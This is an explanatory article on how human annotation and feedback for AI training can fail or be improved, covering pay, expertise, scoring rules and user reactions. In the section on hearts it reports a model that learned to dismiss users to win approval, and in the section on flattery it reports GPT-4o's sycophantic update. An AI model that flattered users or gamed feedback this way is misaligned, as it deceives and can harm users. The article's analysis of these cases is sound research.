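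Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 people on Prolific to label 200 short texts and to label them again two weeks later. People repeated their own first label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore be inconsistency within each person. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary texts.

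They had hoped that repeats would also explain disagreement. If people disagree with one another but give the same answers when asked again, the task is presumably a matter of opinion. If they also contradict themselves, it is presumably ambiguous or difficult. This idea failed their only test of it, in which two trained researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The categories didn't predict the pattern of agreement. However, the two researchers barely agreed on the sorting, so either the idea or the test could be at fault.

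Asking annotators for reasons gives clearer results. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs, and explained each label. At least a month later, each of them saw everyone's labels and explanations without names and said which made sense. The annotators had originally given 878 labels, counting each different label on a pair once. For 129 of these, or about 15%, the annotators who had given the label rejected every explanation they had written for it. The remaining 749 labels still averaged 1.5 per pair. This suggests that some of the disagreement was error, but a lot of it survived a second look. Some annotators may also have changed their minds because a colleague's explanation persuaded them, which is not quite the same as having made a mistake.

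### Is the problem the item or the annotator?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to estimate where errors come from. Their model adds up separate contributions to the log-odds of an error:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \text{baseline} + \text{item} + \text{annotator} + \text{round}$$

They fitted it first with an error defined as a departure from the consensus. They then fitted a version without the round, in which an error was a label that its own author later rejected. Converting their estimates into probabilities gives:

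| | Error = departs from consensus | Error = author later rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical item and annotator | 18% | 7% |
| Item one standard deviation harder | 32% | 8% |
| Annotator one standard deviation more error-prone | 23% | 21% |

The apparent source of the errors depends on what the labels are compared with. If they are compared with the consensus, the errors come mostly from difficult items, and a requester might rewrite the instructions. But almost all the errors come from particular annotators when the comparison is with people's own later views, so the requester might retrain those annotators instead. With only four annotators, the figures in the last row are very rough.

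### When disagreement is information

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five reasons why a label might be wrong, and all five could arise with the warfarin question. The contractor might ignore the instructions (error). The instructions might not say whether safety matters more than tone (ambiguity). The conversation might not mention the patient's other drugs (impossibility). Two careful people might differ over how blunt a warning should be (subjectivity). The label might also come from the wrong kind of annotator, such as a chatbot when the requester wanted a person's preference.

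Only the first is a reason to blame the annotator. A button for "not enough information to judge" would be easy to add and would separate the third from the second. Harvey and colleagues add that managers who treat every disagreement as an error may refuse to pay people for labels that nobody could have got right.

Disagreement between annotators can also show that the requester has mixed two populations. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers and object to treating annotators as interchangeable. They describe a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, where community members marked more posts as aggressive than students did. If the goal is to measure how those communities read the posts, adding more students makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

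Munir and colleagues go further and argue that platforms manufacture consensus by refusing to pay for dissent. Like the fieldwork on annotation centres, their review doesn't measure how many labels this pressure changes, and some of its evidence is hard to interpret. It cites a finding that certain volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers, but attributes the difference to motivation in one place and to experience of the subject in another. The first explanation calls for better incentives, the second for different annotators.

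### Evidence from outside the task

Repeat judgements only compare annotators with themselves, and agreement only compares them with one another. To find out whether the annotators are right, the requester needs a criterion from outside the task, such as a laboratory result or the verdict of a pharmacist or the patient.

It also helps to check whether labels depend on something irrelevant. Harvey and colleagues describe benchmarks in which a model could identify the annotator who had written an example. For preference comparisons, a requester could test how well response length alone predicts annotators' and users' choices. If it predicts the annotators' choices much better, the annotators are probably using length as a shortcut.

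The most demanding test is whether a label predicts what happens later. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas (2025) argues for judging labels on education partly by their impact, and calls this "close-the-loop" validity. But the outcome has to match the label. Harvey and colleagues mention a project in which annotators marked people's emotions at particular moments in a video. The team then judged those labels by whether a model could tell if someone was generally sad.

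For chatbot answers, the natural outcome is what the user thinks after acting on the advice. *RLHS* (2025) describes a similar test, in which people used an AI model's help to decide whether to buy a product, rated their satisfaction, and rated it again after being told how the purchase would turn out. Satisfaction fell at the second rating when the model had been trained on immediate feedback, but hardly changed when the training feedback took some of the consequences into account. A label that recorded only the first rating would have missed this difference.

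### A study that would test pay and context together

Nobody seems to have compared paid annotators' labels with users' later verdicts while varying both pay and context. The study would not be complicated.

Users would bring their own practical questions, such as how to fix a printer or plan a route. Questions about warfarin would be excluded, because users would act on answers that may be wrong. Each user would write a short note on their situation before seeing an answer, so that their opinion of the answer couldn't influence the note. A week after acting on the answer, they would record whether it was good enough to rely on. Some users would judge it again two weeks later, to show how stable the verdicts are.

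Paid annotators then predict the user's later verdict on the same answers. The researchers assign them at random to one of four groups:

| | Question and answer only | Question, answer and user's note |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Extra pay for each match | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All four groups need identical instructions, because otherwise the bonus groups would be predicting the user's opinion while the others gave their own. They also need the same generous time limit and the same average pay. If groups 3 and 4 earned more on average, the study couldn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of higher pay.

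Half the answers should be successes and half failures, and annotators should know this. Otherwise, if most users are satisfied, annotators can score well by always clicking "good".

To detect a rise in the match rate from 70% to 75%, with an 80% chance of finding it and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75-0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

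independent judgements. But 20 judgements by one person aren't independent, since someone who misunderstands printers will get several printer questions wrong. If judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the number has to grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. That makes about 3,600 judgements from 180 people in each group, and 720 people in all.

Those numbers are enough to compare any two groups. Testing whether the bonus helps five points *more* when annotators have the user's note is much harder and would take about 1,450 people. That test may be more useful, though, because a bonus can't help annotators learn something that isn't on the screen.

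The researchers would also need many different answers. If 720 users supply one each, five annotators per group can judge every answer. Using only 50 answers would save money, but the result might depend on which 50 were chosen. The analysis has to allow for differences between answers as well as between annotators.

If annotators earn $15 an hour and take three minutes per answer, and each user gets $10, the study would cost about $18,000 before staff and platform fees. This is a small fraction of the price Lambert gives for a preference data contract.

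A match rate near 100% is unlikely, because users may not give the same verdict twice. If they repeated their verdicts only 74% of the time, as Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators did, then even someone who knew each user's settled opinion would match a single recorded verdict only about 85% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.74). A group that reached 75% would be about 10 points below that limit.

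The study would mostly cover answers that looked convincing at first, because people don't act on answers they distrust, and this weakness is hard to remove. Such answers are also the most likely to fool an annotator, so match rates might well be higher across a chatbot's full output.

### What should papers report?

Harvey and colleagues point out that many papers don't describe their annotation process at all. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that a single agreement figure often serves as the "gatekeeper" to ground truth in education research. Readers can't judge a label's ecological validity from that figure, because it contains no information about the target or the conditions the annotators worked under.

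A useful report would name the target judgement first. On pay, it would give the rate per task, hourly earnings including time spent on unpaid training, the exact wording of any bonus, and how often the requester rejected work. It would also give the time limit and the spread of times people took. For training, readers need the full instructions, the practice items, and the number of people who failed the screening test. A screenshot is the easiest way to record context, since it shows the layout and any AI suggestions. The report should also give how often annotators chose the same label when they saw an item again, how often they agreed with each other, and how well their labels matched a criterion from outside the task, with a margin of error for each.

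Requesters should also publish the individual labels where they can. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) reports that in many tasks, a significant share of annotators had very low agreement with the majority label (0 to 0.4). If a requester publishes only the majority label, nobody else can find out whether those annotators were careless or belonged to a group with a different view. The paper also recommends releasing annotators' social and demographic details where this is responsible. In a small pool, a few such details could identify someone, so the requester may have to publish broad categories or let researchers apply for access.

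## Which redesigns bring paid judgement closer to the judgement wanted?

The most direct way to learn what a user thinks of an answer is to ask the user. Where that isn't possible, a requester can hire people who ask similar questions in their own work, pay annotators based on later outcomes, or change how annotators reach a verdict. All of these methods have been tried, and each introduces its own errors.

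### Votes from programmers at work

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected feedback from programmers as they worked, through an extension for the code editor VS Code. As a programmer types, the extension shows two suggested continuations from different models. Accepting one with its keyboard shortcut counts as a vote, and a programmer who likes neither keeps typing. The programmers received free use of the models instead of pay, and over three months 1,642 of them cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

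This largely closes the gaps in motive and situation, since the programmers have to work with the code they accept and can see the file it belongs in. Their votes ranked the models quite differently from existing tests. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship) was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding questions, 0.48 with Chatbot Arena overall, and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three fixed coding benchmarks. These figures are rough because the votes covered at most ten models, so a measured 0.62 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.9.

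Chi and colleagues think the rankings differ because the benchmarks test the wrong kind of work. In Brunswik's terms, this would be a failure to sample tasks. Algorithm problems, which are common in benchmarks, made up only 18% of the programmers' work. Switching from algorithm problems to work on websites and servers substantially changed 28 of 90 win rates between models, while switching from Python to other languages substantially changed only six.

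The votes are less informative about whether the code was good. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, so few programmers can have tested the code before voting, and some may have deleted it later. Chi and colleagues suggest measuring how long programmers keep the code they accept. The method also needs a product that people already want to use. Fewer than 1% of suggestions led to a vote, and people voted less when the suggestions were slow to arrive.

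### Hearts, thumbs and replies

Chatbot companies already get plenty of feedback from ordinary use through emoji reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart, which users give to only about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a chat model with different weights on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

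| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model apparently learned to say goodbye, and in one example it answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

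The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences, so its fall doesn't prove that users were worse off. But someone who has just said hello is very unlikely to want to be dismissed. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta project, which trained chat characters used by millions of people. The team kept trained annotators' preferences as the main reward because signals from users remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

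A written reply contains more information than a heart. If the patient with the sore knee answers "but I take warfarin", she supplies the fact the contractor lacked. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such replies help a model repair its answers. When users in real conversations had complained about an answer, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without seeing the complaint and 89% with it. A small model improved from 26% to 53%.

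An AI judge often missed the improvement. When only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A company that relied on such a judge might wrongly conclude that user feedback was useless.

The fix rates for real conversations are uncertain because another AI model classified answers as fixed or not, and its labels agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24). The evidence is better for answers in which the researchers had a model insert an error. For these, the labels agreed well with the human check (kappa 0.81), and feedback raised the fix rate from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

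Training on users' replies has worked less reliably. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that including the content of users' complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also warn against rewarding whatever users praise. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users thank a model for answering a request it should have refused.

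Other replies express only one person's taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI filter to pick out complaints that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 48% passed. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a way to keep the personal complaints, by scoring answers with a reward model that takes the user's earlier conversations into account. This would work for the patient on warfarin if she had mentioned the drug in an earlier conversation.

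### When users approved of flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the sycophantic update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the clicks probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that separates the effects, so nobody outside the company can say how much the clicks contributed.

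The checks before release had the same weakness. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users, which it later called "the wrong call". Users' approval had already helped to train the model, so it was a poor check on the result. The paid expert testers came closer to the judgement OpenAI wanted.

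In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

That seems too strong for thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI says usually mean something went wrong. Thumbs-up clicks are more of a problem, because the patient may well approve of the warm answer before she takes the ibuprofen. Asking her again a week later would be better, as the *RLHS* experiment on shopping advice suggests, but it takes longer and many users won't reply.

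### Professionals who bring their own questions

Another approach is to ask people with relevant training to judge answers to questions from their own field. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers ask about the scientific literature, read two answers with citations and vote for the better one. The first phase involved 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. The site has collected 20,832 votes in all.

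To check the votes, the team drew 100 questions from each of four broad disciplines. When researchers judged the same answers again at least two weeks later, they repeated their vote 94% of the time. A second expert with a similar background agreed with the original vote 82% of the time. The 12-point difference is roughly how much agreement is lost when a well-qualified colleague replaces the original judge, though some researchers may have remembered their votes, which would inflate the gap. AI judges did much worse on a related test that excluded ties. The best, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' votes 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

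Expertise also seems to change what people reward. On Search Arena, a similar site for the general public, answers gained about as much from irrelevant citations as from ones that supported their claims. On SciArena, supporting citations helped an answer, but irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it. Answer length also mattered less there than on Chatbot Arena. Expertise may not explain all of these differences, because the sites differ in other ways, and SciArena removed bold text and bullet points before showing answers.

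Presentation also affects doctors' choices. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to submit medical questions and choose between two models' answers. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had given 1,571 preferences. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote them. Clinicians gave written reasons for only 153 preferences. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy.

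The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, and they acknowledge that a persuasive wrong answer could win. Privacy rules also kept patients' health information out of the questions, so a doctor on MedArena would know about warfarin but might have to leave out the details that make one patient's case unusual.

Expert judgement costs more, although the price depends on the field. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a rate of $35 an hour for contractors with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject they graded. The clinicians on MedArena averaged 2.5 minutes per comparison. A comparison of that length would cost about $1.46 at $35 an hour, and $12.50 at the $300 an hour that Surge AI typically advertised for law, medicine and finance.

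### A health evaluation built by its users

People can also contribute knowledge of their own lives. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), five Indian health organisations described what people in their communities ask and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One worker had dengue fever and asked whether eating papaya leaves would help. Another asked about vaginal birth after a Caesarean, with relatives pressing for a second child.

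Twenty-three workers, twelve of whom had also written questions, judged answers from three models. They earned 20 rupees per evaluation and recorded a voice note to explain each choice. When comparing two answers, they could choose "Not sure".

Hamna and colleagues report that their workers were reluctant to criticise at first, but became much more open to giving critical and nuanced feedback once they understood that they were the evaluators, not the ones being evaluated. This is plausible, given how many annotators work under reviewers who can cut off their income. Explaining this to workers would also be very cheap, since it only takes some training. But the effect is the team's own observation, and they had no comparison group that went without the explanation.

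The workers gave lower and more varied scores than two AI judges. Their scores correlated at only about 0.13 with either AI judge's, while the AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other. Hamna and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed missing information and language weaknesses that the models overlooked. Some of the extra variation could be noise.

The workers said they found accuracy hard to judge and were more confident about clarity and relevance. Local experience helps someone judge whether advice would work in a household where the grandmother decides what everyone eats, but it doesn't teach them about drug interactions. Hamna and colleagues therefore want experts to judge accuracy and safety separately. The workers were aged 19 to 36, and all but one had been to university, so they may not judge as older or less educated users would. They also wrote questions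 on assigned topics and may not have needed the answers themselves.

### Paying on what happens later

Annotators who won't use an answer can still have a stake in it if their pay depends on a later check. The requester might ask for the probability that the user will still be satisfied in a week, then pay according to what the user says. This needs a proper scoring rule, which is a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. A common one is

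$$\text{pay} = S\left[1 - (x - q)^2\right]$$

where *q* is the reported probability, *x* is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not, and *S* is the most an annotator can earn. Suppose *S* is $1 and the annotator really thinks there is a 70% chance that the user will be satisfied.

| Reported probability | Pay if satisfied | Pay if not | Average pay expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
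| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

Under this payment rule, annotators earn the most on average by reporting their true confidence. That would not be so under a simpler rule that paid one cent for each percentage point placed on the correct outcome. An annotator who was 70% sure of one of two outcomes would then earn an average of 58 cents by reporting honestly and 70 cents by claiming to be certain.

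The rule also rewards research slightly. If three more minutes of reading would make the annotator 95% sure one way or the other, expected pay rises from 79 cents to about 95. Those minutes cost 75 cents for someone whose time is worth $15 an hour, so the stake *S* would have to be about $4.62 to cover them. If the requester can check only one answer in ten, and annotators can't tell which, the stake on each checked answer has to be about $46. Someone who always reports 50% collects three-quarters of the stake for no work, so it would make sense to reduce the base pay.

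People who dislike risk will also move their reports towards 50%, where the pay is the same whatever happens. Annotators earn money by predicting the verdict of whoever supplies it. If the patient takes the ibuprofen, comes to no harm and is pleased, the contractor who backed the dangerous answer gets paid. When the judgement is about safety, the later verdict has to come from a pharmacist. As in the bonus experiments, stakes help only if the annotator has the time and knowledge to reach a better answer. Peer prediction avoids the wait for a verdict, but it relies on other annotators instead.

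### Stakes in GPQA and in debates

GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 very hard science questions, tied bonuses to checkable results to get good questions from experts. The question writers had PhDs or were working towards them. They earned bonuses when other experts in the same field answered correctly, and when skilled people from other fields answered incorrectly despite having full access to the web. The people answering earned bonuses for being right.

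Writers earn one bonus when experts answer their questions correctly and another when outsiders fail, which makes the bonuses hard to game. A vague or mistaken question would defeat the experts too, and an easy one would let outsiders succeed. The experts were right 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, even though the outsiders averaged more than half an hour per question. But paying writers when outsiders fail probably favours obscure topics, so the questions aren't a fair sample of what scientists want to know.

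In debate experiments, two debaters argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges reported a probability for each answer, and their score was the logarithm of the probability they had given the correct one, minus a small penalty for each extra round. This rule heavily penalizes confidence in a wrong answer and discourages judges from prolonging the debate. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. All the judges had the same scoring rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed to their accuracy.

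Judges with a good scoring rule can still be misled. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, notes in its *Cognitive Science* that dishonest debaters in earlier OpenAI studies could win with ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

### Time, confidence and discussion

The same AISI research agenda lists open questions about how raters should judge. It assumes that an answer's quality is knowable in principle and that the model knows more about the subject than the rater. Those assumptions fit the question of whether the warfarin answer is safe, but not whether its tone is kind enough.

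Giving raters more time may improve their judgements, but it also means fewer labels for the same money. At $15 an hour, $100 buys 200 two-minute judgements or 80 five-minute ones. The 80 longer judgements are worth far more if contractors need the extra three minutes to look up a drug such as warfarin, but the 200 shorter ones may be better for film trivia. AISI points out that people should ideally decide quickly on both very hard and very easy items, and asks whether raters can learn to divide their time this way.

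The clinicians on MedArena had no time limit. Half of them took less than 55 seconds over a comparison, but one in ten took more than five and a half minutes. A two-minute limit would not affect most of these judgements, but it would cut short the ones that people found worth thinking about. Paying annotators for the time they spend, and checking on unusually slow workers, would probably help more than giving everyone a longer limit.

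AISI also asks whether training should give more weight to confident raters. If stated confidence is accurate and raters make independent mistakes, the right weight for a label is the logarithm of the odds that it is correct. A label given with 90% confidence gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and one given with 60% confidence gets 0.4. But a contractor who has never heard of warfarin may be 90% sure of the dangerous answer. In a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, which AISI cites, pairs of people who shared their confidence when judging faint images did better than either partner alone, but only if both were about equally good at the task.

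Strong preferences are at least more stable than slight ones, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the strong ones to test its models. Its reported percentages imply that this rule would drop 29 of the 75 comparisons that people repeated.

Letting annotators abstain has a similar effect. On SciArena, about 11% of votes were for a tie or for "both bad", and forcing those people to choose would have added noise. However, deleting the items annotators skip leaves a set that is easier than what users bring, so it is more useful for the requester to send those items to someone better informed. Annotators who can skip hard items without penalty will also be tempted to skip slow ones, so the scheme needs a small reward for correct answers or a limit on skipping.

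Nie and colleagues tested whether one form of pooling several raters' answers improves training. Three annotators judged each pair of chat responses. A reward model trained only on unanimous pairs was right on 70.9% of unanimous test pairs, compared with 71.0% for one trained on a single randomly chosen label per pair and 66.8% for an untrained model. Buying three labels per pair therefore did not measurably improve training.

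The extra labels mattered a great deal for testing. When Nie and colleagues scored the same models against single labels, the trained models got between 59% and 60% and the untrained one got 59%, so a requester with only single labels might have thought that training had failed. The labels recorded how engaging a response was. Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement for training too.

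Fewer studies have tested discussion before rating on AI output. In an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018), thousands of people at a live event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's independent answers. Two of the teachers who rated stories for Karpinska and colleagues also settled most of their disagreements by talking.

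If one person in a group of five has heard of warfarin, that person can tell the others about it in a discussion but not through a majority vote. But five people talking for three minutes use 15 minutes of paid time to produce one label, and a confident speaker can persuade the others of something false. Discussion would also hide real differences of taste. A sensible compromise is to record everyone's private ratings first, let them discuss only the items they disagree on, and keep both sets of ratings.

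### Which gap does each redesign address?

The OpenAI contractors on Project Lily see more of the user's conversation, which gives them part of the user's situation but not necessarily the user's motive or knowledge. Every redesign here has the same kind of gap, so a requester would usually need to combine two or three.

| Redesign | Motive | Knowledge | Situation | Main cost or bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
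| Users' votes and reactions during their own work | Yes | No | Yes | Rewards quick approval, and few users respond |
| Users' verdicts after acting on the answer | Yes | Partly, because they see what happened | Yes | Slow, and misses answers nobody acted on |
| Professionals judging questions from their field | Partly | Yes | Partly | Expensive, and presentation still affects them |
| Community members judging local questions | Partly | Partly, but not on technical facts | Partly | Needs training, and a small group may be unrepresentative |
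| Pay based on a later check | Yes | Only if annotators can look things up | No | Large stakes, and limited to answers someone can check |
| More time per item | No | Partly | No | Fewer labels for the same money |
| Stated confidence or abstention | No | Shows where it may be missing | Shows where it may be missing | Can remove hard items and reward false confidence |
| Discussion before the final rating | No | Yes, if someone in the group knows | No | Uses more paid time and can hide real disagreement |
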